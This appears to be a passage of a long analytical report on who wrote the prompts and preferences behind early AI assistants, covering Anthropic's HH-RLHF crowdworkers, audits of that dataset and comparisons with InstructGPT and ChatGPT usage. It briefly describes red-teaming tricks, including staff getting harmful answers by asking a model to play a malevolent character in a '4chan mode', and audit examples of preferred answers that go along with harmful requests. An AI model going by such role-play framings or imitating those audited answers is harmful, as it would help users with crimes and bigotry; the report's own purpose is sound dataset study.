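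Bai and colleagues do not publish each worker's share, so any figure for their data needs assumptions. If the 20 prolific workers wrote 4% each and another 100 people shared the remaining 20% equally, the sum of squares is 20 × 0.04² + 100 × 0.002² = 0.0324, and the effective number is about 31. Assuming 300 others instead of 100 would also give about 31, but the assumption of equal shares matters much more. If five of the 20 wrote 10% each and the other fifteen wrote 2% each, the effective number would drop to about 18. Equal shares give the highest possible value, so 31 is close to a ceiling for the period when Anthropic was choosing whom to keep.

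The select group's later data gives a similar result. The effective number of workers is between 20 and 22 if each site has 15 workers who contribute equally and the weekly split between sites is the one above.

OpenAI's customer prompts were much less concentrated. Given its cap of 200 prompts per customer and the estimate of 5,200 customers, the effective number for the InstructGPT reinforcement learning set would be at least about 186.

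When the effective number of contributors is low, individual workers' habits do not average out. Suppose Anthropic had drawn its workers at random from US adults, and that half of all adults own a pet. With an effective number of 31 contributors, the share of prompts from pet owners would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/31}$, or about 9 percentage points, so it could easily fall between 32% and 68%. With 1,000 equal contributors, the range would be 47% to 53%. Even with unbiased recruitment, then, the data could have differed considerably from what the US public would have asked.

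The effective number counts people, though, and doesn't measure how varied their prompts were. A few workers who ask about tax, poetry and plumbing can cover more topics than fifty businesses that all ask for advertising copy. Anthropic kept people partly for their variety, so its data may cover more topics than a figure of 31 suggests. But those topics still reflect what a small group of people happened to know and find interesting.

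### What the researchers suggested

Anthropic's basic instructions let workers choose their topics, but its researchers also talked to the select workers every day on Slack, where they announced tasks, gave guidance and discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, the researchers posted a list of things to try, which Bai and colleagues reproduce.

Most of the suggestions for helpfulness were about handling text. Workers could paste in something from the internet and ask for a summary in exactly two bullet points, a version in capital letters, or a Reddit post rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. They could give the model a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and ask questions about it or ask for quotations on a particular issue. They could also ask for a very short or very thorough answer, or have the model write something one paragraph at a time.

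The researchers also suggested asking "Who are you?" or "Do you have a family?" and encouraging the model to admit that it was an AI, which may have helped teach later assistants to say so. They proposed asking for help with tasks that only looked bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to make it friendly, so that they could separate helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely.

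For harmlessness, the researchers suggested that workers try tricks such as thanking the model for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and asking for more tips, or talking to it as if it were an old friend. They also suggested nonsense questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, and wanted the model to contradict them. They told workers to treat confident errors about important matters as harmful too.

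Several of these prompts are tests of the model. Few people would ask about machine screws in pasta or an assistant's family mainly because they wanted to know the answer. Researchers had reason to want such tests, which expose failures that everyday requests might miss. But the more workers followed the list, the more the data reflected what Anthropic's researchers wanted to check rather than what the workers would have asked on their own.

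The message influenced how workers judged answers as well as what prompts they wrote. When a worker asked for a very short answer, the researchers wanted that worker to reward the model for being brief, so a single line of the message could lead to both a prompt and the kind of answer preferred for it.

Bai and colleagues do not report how often workers used the suggestions, though the released conversations allow a partial check. If the researchers posted the message after the base tranche, its red-teaming ideas could have affected at most the 2,000 red-team comparisons in the second tranche. Its helpfulness ideas could then have affected up to 74,000 comparisons, and they went to the people who probably wrote most of those comparisons.

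### Who the workers were

Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous survey. The table gives the main results for the 115 general workers and 28 select workers who answered.

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 60 (52%) | 13 (46%) |
| Male | 54 (47%) | 15 (54%) |
| Heterosexual | 94 (82%) | 25 (89%) |
| Aged 18–24 | 0 | 2 (7%) |
| Aged 25–34 | 29 (25%) | 11 (39%) |
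| Aged 35–44 | 39 (34%) | 12 (43%) |
| Aged 45–54 | 27 (23%) | 3 (11%) |
| Aged 55 or over | 18 (16%) | 0 |
| White | 94 (82%) | 19 (68%) |
| Black | 10 (9%) | 1 (4%) |
| Asian | 3 (3%) | 3 (11%) |
| Hispanic | 1 (1%) | 1 (4%) |
| High school or some college | 40 (35%) | 5 (18%) |
| College degree | 62 (54%) | 16 (57%) |
| Graduate or professional degree | 12 (10%) | 4 (14%) |
| No disability | 106 (92%) | 25 (89%) |

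The select workers were younger than the general workers, and more of them had degrees. None was 55 or older, so any questions about retirement, for example, had to come from people imagining it or asking for a relative. Sampling error is a minor concern because 28 of around 30 select workers answered the survey. But the table counts each person once, regardless of how many prompts they wrote. If the three or four most prolific workers were all men in their thirties, that group would have written a larger share of the prompts than the survey suggests.

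Only two of the 143 respondents chose Hispanic, far below the Hispanic share of the US population. Each respondent appears to have picked just one ethnicity, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen White instead, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

The survey had no questions about politics, income, religion, occupation or region, any of which could affect what a person thinks to ask. Education is a weak substitute, since people with the same degree can differ in all of these respects. Because Anthropic collected the answers anonymously, nobody can match them to conversations to see, for example, whether older workers asked about different things.

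Ganguli and colleagues publish the same figures for 115 red-team members, so the two papers report the same survey of general workers. They report that 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census figure they cite. The share is 64% among the 115 people in their table, but adding the 28 select workers raises it to 66%, so the published percentage probably covers both groups. If the census figure counts only bachelor's degrees and some workers had two-year degrees, the real gap is smaller, though it would have to shrink by about 33 percentage points to disappear. The workers were closer to the population on race, with 79% White compared with 75.8% in the census estimate.

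### The red-team workforce

The red team was much larger than the select group. Ganguli and colleagues count 324 US workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Only 115 (35%) appear in the published survey table, so the red team's description is less certain than the select workers'.

Red-teaming was also concentrated, with about 50 of some 300 workers writing roughly 80% of the attacks. Those 50 wrote more than 600 each, while the rest averaged about 28. Assuming equal shares within each group, the effective number of contributors is about 77, which is again close to the maximum these figures allow. The red-team prompts therefore seem to come from a broader set of people than the helpfulness prompts. This complicates comparisons, because the two sets may differ in who wrote them as well as in what Anthropic asked for.

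Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. It found that people could finish at least ten conversations an hour, and so earn at least $15, California's hourly minimum wage at the time. It paid Upwork workers $20 an hour.

Workers were paid by the set, which gave them an incentive to hurry. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter for some group, then changed the group or the letter, so they could produce dozens of attacks with little thought. This problem may have been smaller in the helpfulness data because Anthropic chose the select workers partly for variety, but the Mechanical Turk workers there had the same incentive.

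The workers also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models write harmful programs, even though the models were trained partly on Python code. They suggest that experts might have tried this and that the instructions could have mentioned it, although the researchers had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. Some workers did ask how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

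Anthropic's own staff also attacked the models informally and got harmful answers from an RLHF-trained model by asking it to play a malevolent character. For instance, they could ask it to enter "4chan mode," named after the internet forum known for offensive posts. Anthropic's released dataset contains no attacks of this type.

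## What the released helpful-harmless data contains and how it was reused

Anthropic published its comparisons as HH-RLHF on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Outsiders can therefore read what the crowdworkers typed, but for the prompts from OpenAI's customers they have only the percentage in each category and some invented examples. Three research teams audited HH-RLHF in 2024.

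The training set has 160,800 pairs of answers, and the test set has 8,552. In the training set, 74% of the pairs come from the helpfulness task and the rest from red-teaming. Anthropic set this ratio by deciding how much of each task to pay for, so a topic's share of the whole dataset partly reflects that decision.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two conversations in a pair share an average of 155 tokens, while each final answer averages about 70. A label for a whole conversation therefore depends mostly on the shared part, whereas a label for the final answer describes what the assistant wrote and, when the two answers differ, what the judge preferred.

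### What the crowdworkers asked about

Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model, which groups texts with similar wording, on each part of the data. Topics in the helpfulness conversations included cooking, history and holidays, while those in the red-team conversations included digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic found in both parts consisted of words about the exchange itself, such as "human," "assistant" and "help." The team also found that "oregano" and "squash" were much more frequent in the helpfulness part, while slurs and crime words were much more frequent in the red-team part.

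The cooking words don't show that most of the helpful requests were about food. The comparison favors words that are rare in the other part, and words like "oregano" seldom come up when people are trying to provoke a model. The texts apparently also included the assistant's replies, so one short recipe request could add a dozen cooking words.

Chehbouni and colleagues also clustered the workers' red-team prompts separately, into ten groups they named racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant. Researchers choose the number of groups when they use this clustering method, so the list shows the range of the attacks better than it shows any natural division among them. The irrelevant group includes a question about the noises dinosaurs made. No group is about harmful programs, which fits Ganguli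 and colleagues' observation that the red-teamers never asked for any.

The two parts also mention some groups at different rates. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms and found "old," "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the red-team part. For an experiment, they removed every training pair whose prompt contained any of the 50 terms, which came to 6,724 pairs, or about 4% of the data. The imbalance therefore affects few prompts, but a model trained on this dataset could learn how to answer requests that name these groups mostly from those prompts.

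In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) covered the most text, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to label both versions of all 160,800 training conversations, or 321,600 texts. The model could give each text one or more topics from a list of twelve based on Wikipedia's outline, such as "Health and fitness." It often gave topics that were not on the list, including law, business, education and politics, so the researchers added them. The workers' subjects thus went well beyond recipes and holidays, though the list of topics doesn't show how common each one was.

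GPT-4 also rated the worker's vocabulary as normal or better in 98.5% of conversations. This is expected, since Anthropic chose workers by their writing, but most adults would probably have received the same rating.

### Two-thirds of the conversations were about information

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) classified the conversations by human value. They drew up seven groups of values from journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of technology, and five researchers labeled 6,501 entries by hand. On 200 entries that all five labeled, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the labels and used it to classify 338,704 entries, covering both versions of every training and test conversation.

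The table shows the hand-labeling results, with an example request from each group. The last column is the classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most cases of a value and is usually right when it assigns that value.

| Value | Example of a request | Share by hand | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Where to get a flu vaccination | 37.0% | 0.831 |
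| Wisdom and knowledge | Which military branch has the most personnel | 30.7% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | Robbing a dentist | 9.5% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | Comparing Latinos to animals | 7.6% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Feeling more comfortable around people | 6.1% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | Losing ten pounds fast | 5.9% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Buying a slave | 3.1% | 0.883 |

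The examples suggest that the labels mostly describe what a request is about. A request to buy a slave counts under justice because it raises a question of rights, although the person asking shows no concern for them. The classifier's results support this reading. It assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.84% of the preferred versions and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice to 1.76% of both. If the labels captured the values behind the workers' choices, the two sets should differ more.

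The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each entry, fewer than the average prompt contains. If it kept only the beginning of each text, as such software normally does, it left out the final answer in many of the longer conversations. *Value Imprint* is therefore better evidence of what people asked than of what the judges valued.

Information seeking and wisdom together make up 68% of the hand-labeled entries and 66% of the classifier's preferred versions. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresents values such as justice and well-being, and they worry about models that have to reason about medicine or law. A model probably does learn less about situations that are rare in its training data. But each entry got only one label, and the flu vaccination question was labeled information seeking although it is also about health, so the figures may understate how often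 workers raised such matters. The figures also depend on the split between tasks, since many of the requests about crime and bigotry look like red-teaming, and Anthropic decided how much of that to buy.

People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct. That is accurate enough to show that requests for information dominate, but not to measure the small groups. For example, the classifier's share for justice is little more than half the share found by hand.

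Obi and colleagues ran the same classifier on two other datasets. The two information values made up 84% of WebGPT Comparisons, in which people compared answers to questions, and 93% of a set of instructions answered by GPT-4. Anthropic's data looks more varied by this measure, but the classifier was trained only on Anthropic's conversations, so it may have been less accurate on the other datasets.

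### How good the preferred answers were

GPT-4's other labels in *SEAL* describe the final answers. The table gives the share of answers with each feature.

| Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Creative | 4.2% | 3.8% |
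| Discriminatory | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The preferred answers were only slightly better on average. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Yes-or-no labels don't capture differences of degree, so the two answers were probably equally good in fewer than 73% of pairs.

Revel and colleagues also tested an open reward model that the volunteer project OpenAssistant had trained on this data and three other datasets. In 26% of pairs, it still gave the higher score to the answer the crowdworkers had rejected. In most of those pairs, so did an earlier version that had not been trained on Anthropic's data. Where both versions disagreed with the crowdworkers and GPT-4 preferred one answer, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with them. Revel and colleagues think noisy human choices are part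 of the reason. GPT-4 and the reward model may also share preferences that the workers did not have. These results concern the workers' judgments and provide little evidence about their prompts.

To test GPT-4's labels, Revel and colleagues had two smaller open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. Their labels largely agreed with GPT-4's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On eloquence and sentiment, their labels were in some cases unrelated to GPT-4's. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the smaller models. Agreement among models also can't replace human checks, and the team warns against treating the labels as ground truth.

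Chehbouni and colleagues took a random sample of 10% of the red-team conversations, about 4,200, and manually sorted the answers labeled as more harmless.

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the assistant misunderstood, repeated the question or wrote nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, because the assistant went along with the request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.

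In one conversation, someone who claims to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. The rejected answer proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The preferred answer asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from.

With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is one or two percentage points, but sorting them into the categories takes judgment, and only one researcher read most of them. A second researcher read 400, and Cohen's kappa was 0.50, which with categories of these sizes means the two readers agreed on roughly 70% of them. Their totals for each category were close, although the second reader's counts add up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one is wrong. The team also trained a classifier on its labels to cover the rest of the red-team data. The classifier correctly labeled about 81% of the harmful answers and 79%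 of the unhelpful ones, but only 52% of the acceptable ones, so the hand count is better evidence.

GPT-4 was far more lenient, judging 5.8% of the preferred answers in the whole dataset to be not harmless. Even if all of those were in the red-team part, they would make up only 22% of that part, half the share that Chehbouni and colleagues found. The gap probably comes from different standards. In one conversation, for example, the assistant said it would rather Black Lives Matter were less confrontational, and two of the human readers disagreed about whether this was harmful.

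The quality of these answers depended mostly on the assistant, since a worker shown two bad answers could only mark one as worse. Nearly all the answers came from a model with no preference training. Workers also continued the conversation from the more harmful answer, so by the last turn the assistant had often already gone along with the request.

In the helpfulness part of the dataset, preferred answers averaged 85 tokens and rejected ones 77. In the red-team part, the averages work out to about 39 and 50. A reward model could therefore learn to favor longer replies to ordinary questions and shorter ones to attacks.

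### Harmlessness without a definition

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that Anthropic's red-team instructions defined harm too loosely. Some workers asked about violent crimes and others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, but the conversations aren't labeled by severity and both kinds are weighted equally. They also object to treating leaked addresses, racism and burglary tips as one problem, which they call the "safety bundle," because each may need a different remedy.

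A definition would probably have removed the alphabet soup, but it might not have made the preferred answers much less harmful. For BeaverTails, a later dataset of more than 300,000 pairs, annotators checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the annotators had still marked 45% of the preferred answers as harmful. That is close to the 43.7% in Anthropic's data, although the two teams used different standards. Clear categories at least let a developer find and remove the preferred answers that are still harmful, whereas Anthropic's data records only which of two answers was worse.

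### Where the data went

Chehbouni and colleagues count more than 200 models trained on the data and over 1,000 citations of the paper by Bai and colleagues. The model count comes from Hugging Face's list of models linked to the dataset, which can include small experiments that nobody else used and omits models whose developers keep their training data private. Downloads are an even rougher measure, because a single research group can download a dataset many times. Revel and colleagues report monthly downloads of about 108,000 in August 2024, down from 330,000 the month before.

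Many papers that cite the data don't use it. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant citing papers and list only 16 that used it. Half of the 16 used it for safety research and half to test new training algorithms. The second group used it mainly as a convenient source of human choices.

The safety group includes the papers on Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen, both released in 2023. This is the survey's best evidence that the data reached widely used models. But the group covers papers that used the data for training, evaluation or building another dataset, so inclusion doesn't show how much a model learned from it. Chehbouni and colleagues also say that Llama 2 and Google's Gemini adopted helpfulness and harmlessness as training goals, but a company can do that and still collect entirely new prompts.

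Some of the prompts have stayed in use longer than the answers. BeaverTails and the harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, are both built from Anthropic's red-team data. New annotators judged the answers in BeaverTails, but the requests still come from a few hundred US crowdworkers. A developer who switches to BeaverTails therefore gets new judges but not an independent set of prompt writers.

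The data was still in use as a standard research set in 2026. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used it with two other datasets to test whether a small model can replace most human judges. They trained the small model on 30% of the human comparisons and let it label the rest. They then trained a larger model on those labels, giving each pair the weight

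$$C = 2\sigma(z) - 1$$

where $z$ is the small model's score for the answer it prefers minus its score for the other. A pair with equal scores gets no weight, a lead of 1 gives a weight of 0.46 and a lead of 3 gives 0.91. On Anthropic's data, the larger model did better than one trained on all the human labels. This fits the audits, since people's choices between two nearly equal answers carry little information. However, "better" here means that a separate reward model more often scored the new model's answers above those from before preference training, and each result comes from a single run.

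The experiment varied the judges but not the prompts. Afzali and colleagues used requests from the same crowdworkers for every version of the larger model they trained on this data, so the results can't show whether other requests would have produced a better assistant.

None of this shows that today's commercial assistants learn from the 2022 data. Their developers mostly do not disclose their current preference data, and the models in this experiment, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, are research tools. The 2022 data may still influence commercial assistants indirectly, through methods that researchers chose because they worked well on it.

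The audits support calling the requests varied, which may be enough for testing a training algorithm. There is much less evidence that they represent what people ask an assistant to do. About a quarter of the data consists of attempts to provoke the model, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use. GPT-4 classified only 4.2% of the preferred answers as creative, which suggests that few workers asked for stories or poems. Generation was the largest category among the InstructGPT customers' prompts, but it also included advertisements, so the two datasets can't be compared directly on this point. None of the three teams compared the crowdworkers' requests with a sample of what the public asks.

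## How later mass-market use differs from the early prompts

By July 2025, more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, about a tenth of the world's adults. An estimated 5,200 customers wrote the prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, and a few dozen crowdworkers wrote most of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. A larger group could still ask for much the same things, so comparing later prompts with the early ones requires records of what people typed.

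### How OpenAI classified ChatGPT messages

The most detailed records come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and picked one message at random from each. The sample excludes deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who were logged out, gave an age under 18, or opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It therefore probably underrepresents schoolwork and private matters.

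A language model, GPT-5 mini, classified the messages, and no person read them. It put each message in one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. With separate instructions, the model also classified whether each message was likely part of someone's paid work, and whether the user was asking for information or advice ("Asking"), wanted something produced ("Doing") or was doing neither ("Expressing").

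To check the model, OpenAI staff labeled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the staff's majority label was 0.83 for work, 0.74 for intent and 0.56 for topic. The staff agreed with one another less (0.66, 0.60 and 0.47), but a majority label is less noisy than one person's, so the model was not necessarily better than a person. The topic shares are the least certain of the three results. In most of its topic errors, the model confused information with guidance, which are hard to tell apart.

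Six of the seven researchers list OpenAI as an affiliation, and outsiders cannot check the results against the messages. The researchers did publish most of their instructions to the model, along with its labels for 100,000 WildChat messages.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular release called Signals. The company classifies 100,000 messages a month with the same instructions, so the later figures are reasonably comparable with those from 2025. It adds a small amount of random noise to the results to protect privacy.

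### What people ask ChatGPT for

The table gives the topic shares that Chatterji and colleagues report for July 2024 and about a year later. The last row is 100% minus the other rows, so it includes their rounding errors.

| Topic | What it includes | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | Tutoring, how-to advice, ideas, health and fitness | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | Editing, emails, translation, essays, fiction | 36% | 24% |
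| Seeking Information | Facts, products, recipes | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | Making or analyzing images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Self-Expression and Other | Small talk, relationships, role play, unclear requests | 7% | 11% |

Over the whole period, guidance made up 28.3% of messages and writing 28.1%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study. Tutoring alone made up 10.2%, more than twice the share for programming. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

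OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three topics still led in the second quarter of 2026, when 7.8% of messages involved multimedia. The evidence OpenAI gives for the title is that people are more than twice as likely to ask for a task at work as outside it, which doesn't show a shift from questions to tasks over time. In the 2025 study, Doing instead fell from about 46% of messages in July 2024 to 34.6% a year later.

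### Work, coding and what consumer accounts miss

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold. The work share kept falling through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI describes the balance between work and other messages in the following quarter as in line with past trends.

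InstructGPT's categories do not separate work from leisure, so there is no early figure to compare with these. The customers were mostly building or testing products, which suggests that work made up much more than 27% of their use.

InstructGPT's fine-tuning data contained very little code, and programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Both sources may understate how much people use language models for programming. OpenAI had a separate model for code during the InstructGPT project, and the ChatGPT study excludes coding tools that reach OpenAI's models through the API. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers' move to such tools may explain why Technical Help's share of messages fell. The number of Technical Help messages still more than doubled because total use grew so quickly.

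Other assistants receive a different mix of prompts. Chatterji and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which 33% of work-related conversations with its assistant, Claude, were about programming. They attribute part of the difference from ChatGPT to the kinds of people who use each product. The Anthropic figure covers only conversations that might involve a job, so the closest ChatGPT figure is the Technical Help share of work messages, which was just over 10% in July 2025, less than a third of Claude's share. Mass-market use has no single prompt distribution, and the comparisons with ChatGPT in this section would look different if they were made with Claude.

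The ChatGPT figures also exclude business, enterprise and education accounts. In *Signals individual data*, which now runs to September 2026, OpenAI warns that the results probably underrepresent business and technical use. Some of the fall in the work share could be due to workers moving to accounts their employers pay for.

### Who the users are

In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users whose first names suggest a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 the figure was 48%. A year later, people with typically feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Names are a rough guide to gender, and the counts exclude everyone whose name is ambiguous or missing from the name lists.

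ChatGPT's early users were much more likely to be men than Anthropic's crowdworkers, about half of whom were women. No gender figures exist for OpenAI's API customers, so saying that they resembled ChatGPT's first users would be a guess.

ChatGPT's users and Anthropic's crowdworkers differ more sharply in age. In the 2025 study, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the ChatGPT messages from adults who gave their age. Only 2 of the 28 select crowdworkers Anthropic surveyed were under 25. Young adults are more likely than most people to be studying, and tutoring is one of ChatGPT's most common uses, so Anthropic's data may contain too few sincere requests for coursework help. The age gap has since narrowed a little. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of messages from people over 35 had risen over the previous year in nearly every country.

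Between May 2024 and May 2025, adoption grew especially fast in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. Anthropic, by contrast, took nearly all its prompts from people in the United States.

Language is the clearest difference, because measuring it doesn't require judging what counts as advice or writing. By June 2026, people who mainly used a language other than English made up over half of ChatGPT's active users, with Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic the most common of those languages. At most about 4% of InstructGPT's data was in languages other than English. This compares a share of users with a share of prompts. If people who write in English send more messages than others, the gap in messages is smaller, but they would have to send many times more for it to disappear.

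### Matching InstructGPT's categories to ChatGPT's

For tasks, the natural measure is the one from the invented example of business copy and personal advice, namely the share of prompts that would have to change type for one mix to match the other. Statisticians call it the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of category $k$ among InstructGPT's customer prompts and $q_k$ is its share among ChatGPT messages. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 100 percentage points if they share no categories. The formula requires the same categories for both sources, but OpenAI used a different set for each, so someone has to decide which categories match.

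A generous mapping uses three broad groups. "Making content" combines InstructGPT's generation, rewriting and summarization with ChatGPT's Writing, Technical Help and Multimedia. "Answers and ideas" combines InstructGPT's brainstorming and both kinds of question answering with ChatGPT's Seeking Information and Practical Guidance. Everything else goes in the third group.

| Group | InstructGPT | ChatGPT, July 2024 | ChatGPT, mid-2025 |
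|---|---|---|---|
| Making content | 56.4% | 50% | 36% |
| Answers and ideas | 26.2% | 43% | 53% |
| Everything else | 17.3% | 7% | 11% |
| **Distance from InstructGPT** | | **17 points** | **27 points** |

By this measure, about a quarter of InstructGPT's prompts would have to change type to match ChatGPT's mix in mid-2025, and the gap grew by 10 points in a year. The grouping puts guidance and information together, so the classifier's most common confusion does not affect it. But it also counts requests for a Facebook advertisement and a picture of an astronaut as the same type.

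A strict mapping combines categories only if their definitions are close. Chatterji and colleagues classify two-thirds of Writing messages as requests to modify text, 36% of Practical Guidance messages as tutoring, and another 30% as how-to advice. These shares are averages for the whole period, and the next table is based on the assumption that they also held in mid-2025.

| InstructGPT categories | Share | Closest ChatGPT categories | Share, mid-2025 | Difference |
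|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Personal writing, fiction | 8% | 37.6 |
| Rewrite, summarization | 10.8% | Editing, translation, arguments and summaries | 16% | 5.2 |
| Open QA | 12.4% | Seeking Information | 24% | 11.6 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Creative ideas, health advice | 9.9% | 1.3 |
| Chat, other | 11.9% | Self-Expression, Other | 11% | 0.9 |
| Closed QA, classification, extraction | 8.0% | None | 0% | 8.0 |
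| None | 0% | Tutoring, how-to advice | 19.1% | 19.1 |
| None | 0% | Technical Help, Multimedia | 12% | 12.0 |

The differences add up to 95.7, so the distance is half that, about 48 points, nearly twice the generous figure. It would be slightly larger if health advice, which isn't much like brainstorming, had its own row.

The first mapping also shows public use moving away from the early prompts over the year, while the strict one shows no net change. Under the strict mapping, the distance was still 48 points in July 2024. Writing fell, which reduced the overlap with InstructGPT's large "generation" category by 4 points, but small talk and unclear requests grew, which increased the overlap with its "chat" and "other" categories by the same amount. Someone could therefore support either conclusion about the trend by choosing the mapping that fits it.

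### Why the distance has no single value

InstructGPT's categories mostly describe the form of a task, while ChatGPT's topics mostly describe its purpose. For example, one illustrative InstructGPT prompt is a question about how to take the derivative of the sine function, which Ouyang and colleagues classify as open question answering. ChatGPT's classifier would probably label it tutoring, because its instructions list explaining derivatives as an example. The strict mapping would then count the same question as two different kinds of request.

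Chatterji and colleagues' definitions are not entirely consistent either. They count "argument or summary generation" among the requests to modify text that the user provides, but their instructions to the classifier define it as writing about topics that the user has *not* provided in detail, with a three-paragraph essay on Abraham Lincoln as an example. Under InstructGPT's scheme, that essay would be generation. Argument or summary generation was the fourth most common of the five kinds of writing, so it made up at most about 22% of Writing. Moving that much to the first row of the strict table would reduce the distance from 48 to about 43 points.

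OpenAI also removed near-duplicates from InstructGPT's prompts and capped the number from each customer, whereas the ChatGPT sample has no cap. If 10 customers each typed 2,000 requests for summaries and 1,000 others each typed six requests for advertisements, summaries would be 77% of the raw traffic but only 25% of the prompts after a cap of 200 per customer. OpenAI's cleaning of the early data could therefore have made the difference between early and later use look larger or smaller than it was.

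For the ChatGPT figures, the researchers drew one message from each sampled conversation, so a conversation of forty messages counted the same as a conversation of one. The figures are therefore not quite shares of all messages. InstructGPT's prompts were not grouped into conversations, since each one was a complete request.

ChatGPT's own mix of uses shifted by 14 points across the three broad groups between July 2024 and mid-2025, measured with the same classifier and sampling rules at both dates. The generous estimate of the distance between InstructGPT and ChatGPT in mid-2025 is about twice that. A prompt set that matched public use perfectly in 2024 would therefore have been noticeably out of date a year later.

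### The early prompts look more like work

The Asking and Doing labels match InstructGPT's scheme better than the topics do, because both schemes describe the kind of reply the user wants. The Asking and Doing labels also agreed more closely with human labels. In the next table, InstructGPT's generation, rewriting, summarization, classification and extraction categories are under Doing, and question answering and brainstorming are under Asking.

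| Source | Doing | Asking | Expressing, chat or other | Distance from InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT customer prompts | 61.8% | 26.2% | 11.9% | |
| All ChatGPT messages, July 2024 | 46% | 46% | 8% | 20 points |
| All ChatGPT messages, June 2025 | 34.6% | 51.6% | 13.8% | 27 points |
| Work messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | 56% | 35% | 9% | 9 points |

The early customers' requests were much closer to what people later asked ChatGPT at work than to what they asked it in general. Brainstorming could arguably be classified as Doing, since the model produces the list of ideas. Reclassifying it would increase each distance from the early prompts by about 11 points, but work messages would still be the closest. This supports describing InstructGPT's prompts as reasonably typical of office tasks but not of the personal questions that now make up most consumer use.

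Writing was a large part of both early and later use. Generation, rewriting and summarization made up 56% of InstructGPT's customer prompts, and writing was the most common topic among ChatGPT's work messages, at about 40% in July 2025. Only about a fifth of those InstructGPT prompts were for rewriting or summarization, while Chatterji and colleagues classed two-thirds of ChatGPT's writing requests as modifying text. Even without any of the essays and summaries on topics the user chose, at least 44% of the writing requests were for editing or translation. ChatGPT's users therefore seem to bring their own drafts more often, though the difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, because InstructGPT's generation category includes some prompts with source material, such as an email and some points for a reply.

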